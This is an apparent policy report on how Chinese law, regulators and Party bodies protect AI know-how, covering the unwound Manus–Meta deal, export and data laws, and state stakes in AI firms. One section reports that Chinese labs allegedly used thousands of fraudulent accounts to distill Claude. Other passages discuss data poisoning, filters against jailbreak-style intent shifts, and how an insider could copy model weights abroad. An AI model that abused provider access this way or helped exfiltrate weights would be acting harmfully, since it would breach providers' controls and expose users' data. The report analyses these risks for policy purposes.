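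In August Manus told users that it had to delete some of the data created since 29 December 2025, the day it announced its sale to Meta. Users had until 24 August to download their work and could restore it to Manus from 25 August. The deletion was an attempt to return to the situation before the deal, but it did not address what Meta's engineers had learned.

What happened to the source code is much less clear. Accounts of the separation cover data access, user files and shares, but not whether Meta had copied Manus's code or whether anyone checked that it deleted any copies. Such a check would be difficult because an auditor can search servers for copied files but cannot tell whether a Meta engineer has rebuilt a useful design from memory.

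Most of the Manus team seems to have stayed together. *Manus官宣5亿美元新一轮融资* (杨, 2026) cites people close to Manus who said the team had changed little. Manus announced its return to independence on 1 September, with the original founders still in charge.

The founders also regained their freedom to travel. In mid-August, the Financial Times reported that China planned to lift the restrictions and that regulators had promised not to disturb Manus's business once it separated from Meta, according to a summary in 信報財經新聞's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令*. A person familiar with the matter told Lianhe Zaobao that by October both men were free to leave and Xiao had already traveled between China and Singapore. The timing suggests that officials used the restrictions as leverage to undo the deal, although they never confirmed this.

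Meta got money back for Manus from a group of earlier investors. Lianhe Zaobao's *消息：中国投资者计划以20亿美元回购Manus* (2026) reported that the investors planned in June to pay $2 billion, the same price Meta had paid. A person close to the deal later said that Tencent, HongShan (formerly Sequoia China) and others had raised new funds and bought the shares from Meta. The final price is not public.

On 8 October, Manus's parent company announced that it had raised more than $500 million. Boyu Capital and IDG Capital led the round, and Tencent, HongShan and the Chinese venture firm ZhenFund also took part, according to AsiaOne's *Manus raises more than $639m after Meta exit* (2026). The round valued the company at $4 billion, or roughly $3.5 billion before the new money, well above the reported price Meta paid less than a year earlier.

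China regained influence over Manus without forcing it to close its foreign offices. Lianhe Zaobao's *财经人语：卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reports that in December Manus still had more than 100 employees in Singapore and had kept its business in Japan and San Francisco. However, its ownership is now mainly Chinese, all 17 jobs it advertised in October were in Beijing, and it is developing a product for the Chinese market.

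The unwinding may also have brought some American know-how to China. For about five months, Manus employees worked inside Meta, one of the largest US AI developers, and some had access to its internal systems. They now work for a mostly Chinese-owned company that is expanding in Beijing. No report shows that they took anything confidential, but they still remember what they learned about Meta's methods, as Meta's staff remember what they learned about Manus's.

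### The export catalogue left most AI uncovered

Export controls could in theory have stopped Manus's technology from leaving China before the sale. China first published its catalogue of controlled technologies in 2001. Companies may not export technologies listed as prohibited, and they need a license to export those listed as restricted, according to the Shanghai government's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025). Officials can list a technology to protect national security, the public interest, health or the environment, among other reasons.

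CSET's *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), an English translation from a Georgetown University research center, includes the July 2025 changes. The prohibited part has 23 entries, ranging from silkworm breeding and traditional papermaking to satellite encryption, and none covers AI models.

The main AI entry, 086501X, was listed in 2008 and is in the restricted part of the catalogue. It covers information processing, including speech recognition, speech synthesis and interfaces for interacting with AI. But Chambers notes that the controls on these technologies apply only to versions designed specifically for Chinese or the languages of China's ethnic minorities. Since 2020 the catalogue has also restricted technology for personalized recommendations based on data analysis, the kind that chooses videos for TikTok users.

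An English-language agent like Manus does not clearly fit any of these categories, and neither does a general method for training a language model. Kenneth Zhou thinks the deal raised serious export-control concerns only to the extent that Manus's technology fell into a controlled category. Chambers concludes that the public evidence cannot show whether it did. The security review let the government act without settling this question.

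The Export Control Law of 2020 separately covers military, nuclear and dual-use items (those with both civilian and military uses), including technology and related data. The July 2025 notice that updated the catalogue places any listed dual-use technology under these stricter controls. The law can also apply when someone in China gives a controlled item to a foreign person or organization, so a transfer may count as an export even if nothing crosses the border.

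MOFCOM's October 2026 proposal on AI technologies would fill much of the gap in the catalogue. A company in Manus's position before July 2025 might then need a license to transfer its code or training methods out of China. A license requirement can protect know-how better than a later order to sell, but only if officials can describe the technology precisely and find out when a company transfers it.

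### Order 837 and the move abroad

Order 837, the State Council's outbound investment rules, took effect about two months after the Manus decision. Outbound investment includes non-cash contributions to a foreign company, so Beijing Butterfly Effect could have needed approval or registration under the older rules if it had contributed shares, technology or intellectual property to the Singapore company. The NDRC and MOFCOM had issued those older rules separately. Order 837 is a single State Council regulation covering outbound investment, and it ranks above ministry rules.

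The order also covers sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance across borders and training people. This matters for AI because a team can transfer its know-how without copying a file. If a Hangzhou company opened a Singapore office and sent ten engineers there to teach new colleagues how it trains its models, the office could soon repeat the company's work, even though the only recorded payment might be the office rent.

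The outbound rules let officials step in when a company starts to move, while its code and most of its staff are still in China. In the Manus case, the government announced its inquiry about six months after the company had moved its headquarters abroad. The rules are much less useful against a founder who starts a company abroad, or an engineer who emigrates alone and joins an existing foreign company. Controls on individual travel, including the exit bans in Order 841, are more relevant in those cases.

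### Limits on American money

Foreign investors can also get know-how without buying the company. An investor with a board seat, as Benchmark had at Manus, may see product plans, research budgets and descriptions of technical problems. It may also press the founders to sell to a foreign buyer, since a sale is one of the main ways venture funds earn their money back.

Shortly before the Manus decision, Bloomberg reported that Beijing was considering a rule requiring Chinese AI companies to get approval before seeking US investment. Moonshot and ByteDance had already received warnings, according to Gordon's account of that report. This evidence is weaker than the published order on Manus, and the rule may never take effect.

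China's securities regulator has also been treating "red chip" structures more strictly, according to Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). In these structures, a holding company outside mainland China owns a Chinese business and sells its own shares on a foreign or Hong Kong exchange. This helps founders raise money from international investors, but it also makes it easier to transfer control of the business without selling any shares in China.

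US rules also restrict American investment in Chinese AI, so a founder who stays in China may struggle to raise American money even with Beijing's permission. A founder who moves to escape the US rules may attract Beijing's attention. Still, neither government seems to object to all foreign-linked money. IDG, which helped lead the new investment in Manus, is known in China as a long-established dollar fund.

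### Does undoing a sale deter the next founder?

The order has probably made US companies more cautious about buying AI startups with Chinese roots. Lian Jye Su, an analyst at the research firm Omdia, told the Associated Press that it could deter similar acquisitions. A buyer now risks having to give a company back after paying for it and spending months absorbing it. Chinese authorities have since stopped SoftBank of Japan from buying the robotics business of the Swiss company ABB, because the $5.4 billion deal included operations in China. The two companies are considering leaving those operations out of the deal.

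The effect on founders is harder to predict. Xiao and Ji could not travel freely for several months and lost the chance to build their product inside Meta, but they kept running the company, which is now worth more than Meta reportedly paid. Its early investors received money from the first sale, and some later bought back in. If they paid the $2 billion planned in June, their shares were soon worth much more. Another founder might conclude that the penalty for a blocked sale is bearable. But Manus had a popular product and sought funding when investors were eager to back AI, and a weaker company might not have survived the separation from Meta.

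Some founders may respond by leaving earlier. Gordon suggests they could set up their companies in Singapore or the United States from the start. A company that had never done research in China would have fewer of the connections that brought Manus under review. The team would then leave China before building anything the state could protect, and China would have no later sale to block.

The order came too late to stop Meta's engineers from learning what Manus staff had already shared, including how they had designed the product. The state could still change who owned the shares and cut off further cooperation, which limited how much more Meta could learn.

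## What do China's data-security and secrecy laws require of AI developers?

Chinese law requires an AI developer to secure its computer systems and to get official clearance before sending certain data abroad. Neither the Data Security Law of 2021 nor the Cybersecurity Law mentions model weights, a developer's most valuable file, so the stricter rules cover weights only if officials place them in a protected class. The State Secrets Law could impose much tougher security on an unreleased model, only if the model counts as a state secret. The known enforcement cases mostly concern users' data and harmful content, and none involves a stolen model.

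### What counts as data?

The *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021), in the National People's Congress' official English text, defines data as any record of information, electronic or otherwise. This includes weights files, source code, training text, chat logs and notebooks of failed experiments. Know-how that exists only in engineers' memories is not a record, so the law does not cover it.

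Everyone who handles data must run a data-security system that covers their whole operation, train their staff and take suitable technical measures. They must also watch for weaknesses, fix them at once, and tell users and the authorities about any security incident.

Companies that handle important data must also name the people responsible for its security, assess the risks regularly and report the results to the authorities. Officials grade data by its importance to the economy and society, and by the harm that altering, leaking or misusing it would cause. Ministries, regions and industries then write catalogs of the important data in their own fields.

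According to DigiChina's *Translation* (2021), an annotated English version from Stanford University, these reports must describe the type and amount of important data, the risks to it and the company's countermeasures. A regulator could use them to find careless developers, but they are also another place for foreign spies to look for developers' weak points.

The law requires stricter management of core data, which covers data concerning national security, the lifelines of the economy, important aspects of people's lives and major public interests. The law does not describe what stricter management involves.

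### Are weights, training data and chat logs important data?

Officials would have good grounds for listing a leading model's weights in the catalogs. A foreign rival that obtained the weights could gain a commercial or military advantage, which fits the law's test of harm to national security. But a company cannot tell from the law alone whether its model qualifies, because that depends on the catalogs.

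Under the CAC's March 2024 rules on cross-border data flows, a company does not have to apply for a security assessment of important data unless the authorities have told it that its data is important or have published a list that includes it. If neither has happened, a developer could send its weights to Singapore without this assessment, although export controls might still apply. Officials may have notified DeepSeek or Alibaba privately, and outsiders would probably not know if they had.

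Whether training data counts as important data depends on where it came from. Text from public websites is unlikely to qualify, while detailed maps, health records or factory data might already be in an industry's catalog. The law does not settle whether a model trained on important data becomes important data itself. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, so a regulator could argue that the weights contain some of the protected data.

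Chat logs are harder to classify because the developer does not choose what users type. One log might contain a recipe, a patient's medical history and a drawing of an army base. Much of what users type is personal information, which a separate law covers, and some of it could be important data or even a state secret.

### Foreign servers and foreign courts

The rules for sending important data abroad depend on the kind of company. The strictest apply to operators of critical information infrastructure, meaning systems in fields such as telecommunications, energy and finance whose failure or data leaks could severely endanger the country. These operators must store important data and personal information in China, according to CSET's English translation of the amended law, *Cybersecurity Law of the People's Republic of China* (2026). If they have a real business need to send it abroad, they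 must first pass a security assessment.

The State Council decides what counts as critical infrastructure, and the law does not list AI models. A large cloud provider such as Alibaba seems more likely to qualify than a startup that only builds models. Other companies follow the CAC's separate rules for exporting important data.

Under penalties set by the National People's Congress, a company that illegally provides important data abroad faces a fine of up to 1 million yuan, or up to 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) in serious cases. Officials can also suspend the business or revoke its license, and they can fine managers and other people directly responsible up to 1 million yuan.

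A separate rule requires approval from the Chinese authorities before any data stored in China can be given to foreign courts or police, whether or not it is important data. For example, if a US court ordered Moonshot to hand over training records in a lawsuit about copying an American model, Moonshot would need approval before it could comply. The rule restricts one legal route by which code or written know-how could leave the country, but it does not cover transfers to a private company.

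Chinese police and state security agencies can obtain data much more easily. They can demand it for national security or criminal investigations after internal approval procedures, and the company must cooperate.

### What must a developer do to secure its computers?

The Cybersecurity Law contains most of the practical security duties. Its first amendments since its adoption in 2016 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the Library of Congress' *China* (2026). They raised fines, extended the law's reach abroad and added an article on AI. The new article commits the state to supporting algorithms, training data and computing power, and to monitoring AI risks more closely. It does not specify how developers should protect a model.

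Those instructions come from the graded protection scheme, which sorts computer systems into five levels by the harm that a successful attack would cause. At level 1, an attack would harm only particular people or organizations. At level 3, it would threaten national security or severely threaten social order and the public interest. At level 5, it would pose an exceptionally severe threat to national security.

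A cluster of servers holding an unreleased model belongs at rank 3 or above if officials consider theft of the model a threat to national security, but rank 1 or 2 might be enough if they consider it a commercial loss. The police run the ranking scheme, and their 2007 rules required rank 3 systems to undergo testing at least once a year.

CSET's translation lists the same basic duties for operators at every rank. They must write security rules, name a responsible person, defend against viruses and intrusions, and monitor the network. They must keep network logs for at least six months and use measures such as encryption and backups of important data. Operators of critical infrastructure must also test their security every year and run background checks on staff in key positions.

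A company that neglects its basic duties may at first receive only a warning or a fine of up to 50,000 yuan, about $7,000. If a large data leak follows, the fine can reach 2 million yuan. The maximum fine, 10 million yuan, applies to exceptionally severe consequences, such as critical infrastructure losing its main functions.

These fines do little to correct firms' underinvestment in security. Even if every theft led to a $1.5 million fine, a measure that cut the risk of theft by five percentage points would save the firm only about $75,000 in expected fines. The threat of losing a license could matter much more if companies believed that officials would close a leading AI developer.

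### Which duties make a model harder to steal?

Intrusion defenses, encryption and monitoring directly protect a weights file. Background checks and annual tests would help too, but this law requires them only of critical infrastructure operators. These measures resemble the ordinary protections RAND expects a developer to have before adding defenses against leading state hackers.

The requirements are also very general. The law requires protection against unauthorized access but does not limit how many people a company can authorize, so a company could encrypt its stored weights and still let hundreds of employees download readable copies. How secure the weights are depends largely on the technical standards for each rank and on how carefully inspectors test the systems.

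Rules that require data to be stored in China make it harder for a foreign cloud company or court to obtain the data, but a hacker can still reach a badly secured server in Hangzhou from anywhere. Naming a responsible manager or filing a risk report improves security only if someone then fixes the problems.

### When does a model become a state secret?

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Guarding State Secrets* (2024) defines a state secret as a matter that bears on national security and interests, has been identified through legal procedures, and may be known only to a limited group for a given period. A company's own "confidential" stamp is therefore not enough to make something a state secret. Eligible subjects include science and technology, economic development, and anything else the national secrecy administration decides to add. The law firm WilmerHale's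 briefing *China Revised the State Secrets Law* (2024) notes that the revision kept this broad definition, which leaves officials considerable discretion.

The secrecy administration and central ministries write detailed lists of what should be secret and at which of three levels. They have to publish these lists only within "relevant" circles, so an AI startup may never see them. Secrecy normally lasts up to 10, 20 or 30 years, depending on the level. Even 10 years is a long time in AI, where today's best training method may be widely known within a year or two.

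Central and provincial bodies can classify information at all three secrecy levels, while city authorities can use the lower two, according to the Chinese text of the State Secrets Law published by NPC Observer (2024), a website about China's legislature. These bodies can also authorize other organizations to classify. The 2024 revision lets the national and provincial secrecy administrations grant this power directly in special cases where the normal method does not work. Since September 2024, bodies with classification authority have had to list their secret matters, according to China Justice Observer's *China Updates Regulation for State Secrets Law* (2024).

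A private company's work can become secret through a government contract. If the army gave an AI company a classified task, the company would have to classify any resulting secrets at the same level as the task. It would also have to sign a secrecy agreement, and some work, such as weapons research, requires an official qualification. Morrison Foerster's *China Strengthens Protection of State Secrets as Revised Law Takes Effect* says the revised law mainly affects government agencies and companies with access to state secrets.

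It is less clear how the law treats a model that a company builds with its own money for its own customers. The national or provincial secrecy administration decides doubtful or disputed cases, and in a suspected leak it also assesses whether the material was secret and at what level. An engineer might therefore learn that a model was a state secret only after copying it. The requirement for legal procedures suggests that this assessment should confirm an earlier classification rather than create a new one, but the article on leak cases does not state this explicitly.

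The 2024 revision also introduced "work secrets", which are sensitive government matters below state secrets. This category probably doesn't cover private models. According to Geopolitechs' *Will China's revised State Secrets Law add risks for foreign businesses?*, the provision mainly concerns government staff.

Classifying the model would trigger the strictest security requirements in any of these laws. The company would have to keep the model on specially protected systems that had passed an official inspection. It would also have to limit access to as few people as the work allowed, vet those people, and prevent unauthorized copying. Anyone with access would need permission to travel abroad.

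But a company could hardly run a public chatbot on a model under these restrictions, and it could not release the weights. Classification therefore suits a military model or an unpublished training method much better than a commercial product. This may be one reason no public source shows officials have classified a leading company's general-purpose model.

### What does the Counter-Espionage Law add?

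The Counter-Espionage Law, as revised in 2023, can protect unclassified information. The earlier version covered stealing or illegally providing state secrets and intelligence. The revision added other documents, data and materials "related to national security and interests". The law does not define this phrase precisely, and an unreleased model with strong hacking abilities could easily fit it.

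The law still requires a connection to a foreign party. A foreign spy agency, organization or person must have carried out, directed or funded the act, or someone in China must have worked with them. An engineer's private backup of a model would not meet this test, but a copy paid for by a foreign competitor probably would.

State security agencies enforce the law and can inspect a suspect's electronic devices. They can also designate organizations that need special protection against spying. These organizations must guard sensitive sites and computer systems and supervise staff who leave secret posts. Designating an AI developer could improve its security in ways that a general ban on espionage does not.

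### An engineer copies a model to Singapore

Several laws could apply if an engineer in Hangzhou copies an unreleased model to a rented cloud server in Singapore without the company's permission, and each requires different proof. China's Criminal Law punishes the theft of trade secrets and makes it a separate offense to steal trade secrets for foreigners or provide them to foreigners.

| Law | What the authorities would have to prove | Who would act |
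|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity Law | The engineer stole network data or broke into a system | Police |
| Criminal Law on trade secrets | The model was a protected trade secret and the engineer obtained or disclosed it unlawfully, with the required harm or foreign link | Police and prosecutors |
| Data Security Law | The model was important data and went abroad without the required clearance | The CAC or the regulator for the industry |
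| State Secrets Law | The model was a state secret and the engineer copied or sent it unlawfully | Secrecy administration, which passes suspected crimes to other authorities |
| Counter-Espionage Law | The model was related to national security and interests, and a foreign party was involved | State security agencies |

The theft and trade-secret cases would be the easiest to bring, because the authorities would not need to show that the model belonged to a special class of data. If the theft did not amount to a crime, the Cybersecurity Law would allow up to 15 days' detention and a fine of up to 1 million yuan. It would also bar the engineer from key cybersecurity and network jobs for five years. The commerce ministry could act separately if export controls covered the model.

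Regulators could also fine the company if they found that it had neglected its security duties. They would need evidence of neglect, because a determined insider can sometimes defeat reasonable protections.

If the engineer's manager ordered the transfer so that a Singapore office could use the model, nobody has stolen anything from the company, so there is no theft or trade-secret case. The authorities would have to rely on the model being classed as important data, a controlled technology or a state secret. The gaps in classification therefore matter most when a company moves its own model abroad, as Manus moved its business.

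Punishing an engineer who took a model's weights would not get them back. Copying a 2-terabyte weights file over a one-gigabit-per-second connection would take around four and a half hours, so a company that monitored large outgoing transfers could stop the copying in time. If the company only kept the required logs, investigators might work out exactly how the file was taken, but only months later.

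### Did DeepSeek and Moonshot pass users' prompts to Claude?

The best-known inquiry under these laws concerns data that Chinese developers may have sent to Anthropic, an American developer. In September 2026, The Information's *China Probes DeepSeek, Moonshot Over Potential Data Leaks to Anthropic* reported that the CAC was investigating DeepSeek and Moonshot. Its sources were unnamed people with knowledge of the matter. The inquiry followed a 154-page report that Anthropic published on 10 September.

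Anthropic accused seven Chinese developers of relaying customers' requests through its Claude models and collecting the answers for distillation. Someone using a Chinese chatbot might not know that the company had forwarded their question to Claude. Stan (2026) reports in *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* that Anthropic counted roughly 190 million exchanges in total. In one ten-day period, it traced almost 300,000 of Moonshot's requests to 5,380 fraudulent accounts.

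Some of these prompts contained information about military facilities, according to the Israeli news site ynet (2026). CAC staff visited DeepSeek's and Moonshot's offices and questioned executives and employees about the extent of the leak, according to the Russian state outlet Sputnik (2026), which was relaying the Western report. The government reportedly feared that Americans could see sensitive military, police and company data.

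The CAC summoned all seven developers but soon concentrated on DeepSeek and Moonshot, even though Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, compared with about 23 million to Moonshot and 12.1 million to DeepSeek. Jing Yang, a reporter at The Information, said the CAC chose the two because of the examples in Anthropic's report. This suggests that officials cared more about what the prompts contained than about how much the companies had copied from Claude.

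The evidence for the inquiry comes from The Information's article, which other outlets repeated. Stan wrote on 22 September that the CAC had not decided on a penalty and that neither company had commented publicly. To punish the companies for exporting important data, the CAC would have to show that the prompts included such data and that it left China without the required clearance. Forwarding personal information without users' consent could be a separate violation.

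The reported transfers took place between May and July, but the inquiry began only after Anthropic described them publicly. Chinese regulators either had not noticed the transfers or had not thought them worth acting on. The inquiry still seems to have made other companies more careful. Several Chinese AI firms started their own audits in response, according to *IA : en Chine, DeepSeek et Moonshot visés par une enquête* (Rahmoune, 2026).

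### What do regulators enforce in practice?

The CAC's largest penalty under these laws also concerned users' data. In July 2022 it fined the ride-hailing company Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about $1.2 billion), mainly for illegally collecting and handling personal information. The fine was far above the Data Security Law's maximum because the CAC also applied the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows fines of up to 5% of a company's yearly revenue.

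The CAC has investigated AI applications from companies including Alibaba, Zhipu and DeepSeek over both data security and harmful content, according to Digital Policy Alert (2026), a database of digital regulation.

None of these cases involved the theft of weights or know-how. Secrecy may partly explain this, because state security agencies have little reason to publicize a successful theft and Chinese courts hear cases involving state secrets in closed session. But the public cases give developers a much stronger reason to control users' data and chatbot answers than to limit how many employees can copy an unreleased model.

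## How do the Party and state agencies oversee AI companies?

The Communist Party has branches inside many private companies, government bodies own parts of several AI start-ups, and the CAC checks models before companies may offer them to the public. These arrangements give officials considerable influence over AI companies, but there is much less evidence that the arrangements protect weights or know-how, since most of the checks officials have described concern the content of a model's output.

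### What does a Party organization do?

China's Company Law has covered Party organizations (Communist Party branches or committees inside firms) since 1993 and has required them since a 2005 amendment (von Carnap 2025, *Private Enterprise under Xiconomics*). Under the Party's constitution, the threshold is at least three full Party members in one workplace. The company must then let the branch meet and carry out its activities.

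In a state-owned company, the Party committee discusses and decides major questions. The Party constitution gives branches in private companies a weaker role. They guide and supervise the firm's compliance with the law, look after staff and support its development. A branch at a private AI company therefore has no general legal power to stop the company from publishing a model or accepting a foreign buyer.

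Von Carnap describes the daily work of a company's Party branches as teaching staff the Party's ideology, monitoring their loyalty and checking that the company follows regulations. Some branches also help their company get state money or put pressure on its executives. A large company may have hundreds of branches, from small groups on the shop floor to a committee at board level.

A Party branch's influence on decisions probably depends on who belongs to it. The Party can investigate and punish its own members for corruption or disloyalty, and Johnson (2023), in *The CCP Absorbs China's Private Sector*, considers this disciplinary system the main source of the Party's control over companies. A chief scientist who is a Party member has more to fear from ignoring the branch than one who isn't. Johnson draws on Party documents and other public material, and acknowledges that nobody can independently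 verify all of it.

A Party branch could help protect technology by warning staff about foreign recruiters or by telling officials early if the founders plan to move abroad. But none of the tasks von Carnap lists requires branch members to know anything about computer security.

### How common are Party organizations at AI developers?

Private companies in China had 1.6 million Party organizations in 2023, according to official figures cited by von Carnap, which the Party compiles itself. He adds that more than 90% of companies have one on average across sectors, and that experts put the share in the technology industry close to 100%. The 90% figure cannot refer to all private companies, because China has more than 50 million of them. It probably describes companies above a certain size, or those with enough Party members to need a branch.

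There is little evidence on particular AI developers. Alibaba had 200 Party organizations with more than 7,000 members by 2018, but these figures cover the whole group and predate its Qwen models. Johnson found that Alibaba and its financial affiliate Ant have complex Party structures that they rarely disclose to investors, and that ByteDance's structure is hard for outsiders to see. Comparable figures for DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Z.ai are hard to find.

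Few of the industry's leaders are known to be Party members. *Built and Owned* (2026), a report by WireScreen, a US company that traces Chinese corporate records, counts seven among 52 leading figures in Chinese AI, using a list from February 2025. The seven are officials, laboratory directors and one chief executive. The other companies may still have active Party branches, since ordinary employees can form one without the founder.

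### Golden shares

A golden share can give its holder special rights, such as a board seat, a veto or the power to censor content. Von Carnap writes that a state fund usually holds the share, while the CAC typically uses the rights. Nobody has a complete count of golden shares, but the confirmed cases involve subsidiaries of internet companies such as Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and Weibo.

ByteDance, which also builds AI models, is a well-documented case of state investment. In April 2021, an investment company owned by state bodies, including a fund backed by the internet regulator, the CAC, took 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary, according to company records that Reuters reported that August. The subsidiary held licenses for some of ByteDance's news and video services in China. The stake came with one of three board seats, which went to Wu Shugang, a CAC official.

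Little is publicly known about how Wu has used the seat. The other two directors could outvote him on an ordinary decision, so his power would depend on any vetoes in the company's articles and on how willing the other directors were to defy the CAC. He could also learn early about plans to sell or reorganize the subsidiary. TikTok has said that the stake does not affect the group's business outside China.

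Analysts cited by von Carnap think golden shares mainly serve to control data and content at influential internet companies. The ByteDance case fits this view, because the state bought a stake in the company that held the media licenses. A director there might also notice a risky transfer of AI technology, but a board seat does not give the director a reason to inspect the servers that store model weights.

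### How much of the AI start-ups does the state own?

Government bodies own between a fraction of 1% and almost a fifth of each leading AI start-up for which figures exist. WireScreen used filings as of 6 August 2026 to trace the owners of five companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and StepFun, a model developer in Shanghai.

| Company | Founders' position | State ownership |
|---|---|---|
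| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng has an 81.6% economic interest | 0.28%, held by a national AI fund |
| Moonshot | Yang Zhilin holds 51.8% | 18.1%, spread across 18 government bodies |
| Z.ai | Eight shareholders acting together control 30.2% | 4.9%, plus 3.5% held by Tsinghua University |
| MiniMax | Yan Junjie controls the company through shares with extra votes | No figure given |
| StepFun | No current figure | Shanghai state investors joined a funding round in January 2026; percentages not yet available |

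Most of these figures describe the company registered in mainland China. A start-up may also have a holding company in the Cayman Islands, with different shareholders who do not appear in Chinese filings. MiniMax is the exception, because its parent company is listed in Hong Kong and publishes its own register.

None of Moonshot's 13 direct shareholders is a government body. WireScreen calculated the 18.1% figure by tracing each investment fund back to its own investors and multiplying the stakes. For example, if a city owned 10% of a fund that owned 12% of a start-up, the city's indirect stake would be 1.2% (0.10 × 0.12). The largest of the 18 is the national pension fund, with 7.4%, followed by Shenzhen's finance bureau, with 2.7%.

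These bodies do not form a bloc with 18.1% of the votes. Fund managers normally vote the shares, and a pension fund may care more about its returns than about who can copy Moonshot's weights. A state investor could still ask a fund manager for information or object to a sale, but an indirect stake gives officials much less control than the percentage might suggest.

### DeepSeek's only outside investor with a vote

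DeepSeek's state shareholder owns far less but reportedly has a right that the company's commercial investors lack. In June 2026 the company closed a funding round of more than 50 billion yuan. Investors had to put their money into a partnership that Liang manages, according to The Business Times' *China's DeepSeek closes over 50 billion yuan funding with unusual deal structure* (2026). They share in the profits, but Liang makes the decisions.

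The national AI fund contributed 1 billion yuan to DeepSeek's funding round, compared with 10 billion from Tencent and 20 billion from DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, according to press reports collected in Huxiu's *DeepSeek完成超500亿元融资 资本无投票权且锁定五年* (2026). The fund was the only outside investor to receive voting rights. The others got no board seats and agreed not to sell for five years. DeepSeek had not confirmed these terms, and the reports disagree on some amounts.

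The fund's position resembles a golden share because its tiny stake comes with a special right, though no report describes a veto. Huxiu links the vote to decisions about computing power, which would make it a way to steer the supply of chips and data centers. The fund has too few shares to outvote Liang on anything unless the terms gave it more than an ordinary vote.

State involvement seems to have grown since then. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* reports that a further round in October 2026 brought in some of the country's most powerful state-backed institutions. WireScreen's 0.28% figure predates that round, so it is probably too low.

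State capital mostly helps the government steer the industry. Johnson (2025) argues in *Beijing Accelerates State-Led AI Mobilization Under Xi's 'New National System'* that AI companies increasingly have to follow the Party's priorities to get finance, contracts and state data. The balance between control and growth can change. Singer and Sheehan (2025) write in *China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* that Chinese AI policy has moved back and forth between the two since 2017. An investor that wants DeepSeek to grow quickly may have little patience for security measures that slow its research.

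### What does the CAC check before a model's release?

A company must register with the CAC and complete a security assessment before offering the public an AI service that could sway opinion or mobilize people. Han Kun's *中国人工智能监管法规全景解析* (2026), a law-firm overview, traces this test to 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms and 2023 rules on AI-generated media. A general chatbot would normally meet the test even if it were mediocre, but an excellent model for designing chips might not, because the model's technical value is irrelevant.

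Under technical requirements published in 2024, developers must check at least 4,000 samples of their training material by hand and test the model's answers for 31 kinds of security risk. These include calls to overthrow the state, discrimination and violations of other people's rights. The human rights group HRIC (2026) observes that political requirements are increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and run.

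The 2023 rules on generative AI do not apply to a model that a company develops but does not offer to the public in China. An unreleased model can therefore stay outside the registration system while its weights are most secret. Registration gives the CAC a list of public services and some information about their training data, but it is a poor way to find out whether a developer protects its best model from theft.

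### The 2026 inspection campaign

On 30 April 2026 the CAC announced a four-month campaign against misuse of AI. It covered false information and harm to children, as well as whether developers had registered their models, reviewed them for safety and secured their training data, according to Xinhua's *China launches campaign to rectify improper AI content production* (2026).

The campaign's first phase targeted missing registrations, weak filters, poor labeling of AI-generated content, and data poisoning, in which someone plants material in training data to distort a model's answers. In July the CAC reported that it had acted against more than 14,000 websites, apps and AI agents and removed more than 6 million posts and nine open-source datasets, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第一阶段工作* (2026).

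The announcement named five well-known companies as examples of firms that had tightened their controls:

- Huawei added checks on registration and labeling to its app store.
- Alibaba improved its tools for recognizing illegal content.
- Zhipu, now Z.ai, built a system to catch users who change their apparent intent partway through a conversation.
- MiniMax, which the CAC called by its Chinese name, Xiyu, blocked attempts to write viruses and phishing software.
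- DeepSeek added software to detect malicious samples in its training data.

It did not accuse any of the five of breaking the rules. The title of Digital Policy Alert's *Cyberspace Administration confirmed enforcement results of AI application investigation* (2026) describes the investigation as "involving" them, which could mislead readers. The database classifies the campaign as content moderation.

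DeepSeek's removal of poisoned samples comes closest to protecting a model, but it guards against tampering and would not stop an employee from stealing the weights. MiniMax's filter protects other people's computers from MiniMax's users.

The second phase concentrated even more on content. By September the CAC had counted another 5.61 million deleted posts, according to Xinhua's *中央网信办深入开展“清朗·整治AI应用乱象”专项行动第二阶段工作* (2026). All seven types of violation it described concerned content or fake accounts, including altered versions of classic novels and disturbing cartoons for children. Officials in Zhejiang, where DeepSeek and Alibaba are based, visited major platforms and advised each one separately on its internal controls. These visits might have covered access to models, but this does not appear in the published results.

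Officials sometimes name leading AI developers as offenders. In May 2025 a state cybersecurity center listed Zhipu's chatbot and Moonshot's Kimi among 35 apps that had illegally collected personal data, according to *35 AI Chat Apps, Including Zhipu Qingyan and Kimi* (2025). That case, too, was about protecting users.

Much supervision happens in meetings. The CAC and other regulators held 11,159 formal interviews with companies in 2024, up from 8,608 in 2022, according to von Carnap. Officials use these interviews to demand changes before imposing a penalty. They also hold confidential "tea chats" with executives, which leave no public record.

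### Investors and recruiters around DeepSeek

The measures around DeepSeek are more clearly meant to protect technology. The Information reported in March 2025 that the Zhejiang government was screening the company's potential investors. According to The Decoder, the screening seems meant to prevent data leaks and unwanted acquisitions. Founders often explain their research plans to potential investors, so even a first meeting can reveal know-how.

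Screening investors works only if officials know who is behind a fund. Officials may also have motives besides secrecy, since whoever controls access to the founders can favor state-backed or politically connected investors. Central agencies have also intervened in funding. In April 2026, they gave Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance instructions on American investment.

The claim that Zhejiang officials told recruiters to keep away from DeepSeek's staff has weaker support. It comes from Noqta (2026), a Tunisian website summarizing the travel restrictions more than a year after The Information's report. If they did, foreign companies would find it harder to approach DeepSeek's researchers through Chinese headhunters, but could still write to them directly.

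DeepSeek has its own reasons to discourage poaching. GMT Eight's *China's DeepSeek Imposes Anti-Poaching Condition in First External Fundraise* (2026) reports that Liang asked investors during the 2026 funding round to promise not to hire DeepSeek's employees or encourage them to start rival companies. Such a promise mostly protects DeepSeek from its Chinese competitors. If one of its engineers moves to Tencent, the know-how that DeepSeek loses stays in China.

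### Does closer supervision make a model safer?

Party and state influence can let officials act quickly. Officials began screening DeepSeek's investors within about two months of R1's release, apparently without first publishing a rule, while a legislature would have needed much longer. Officials with contacts inside a company might also hear about a planned sale or a suspicious departure before it became public.

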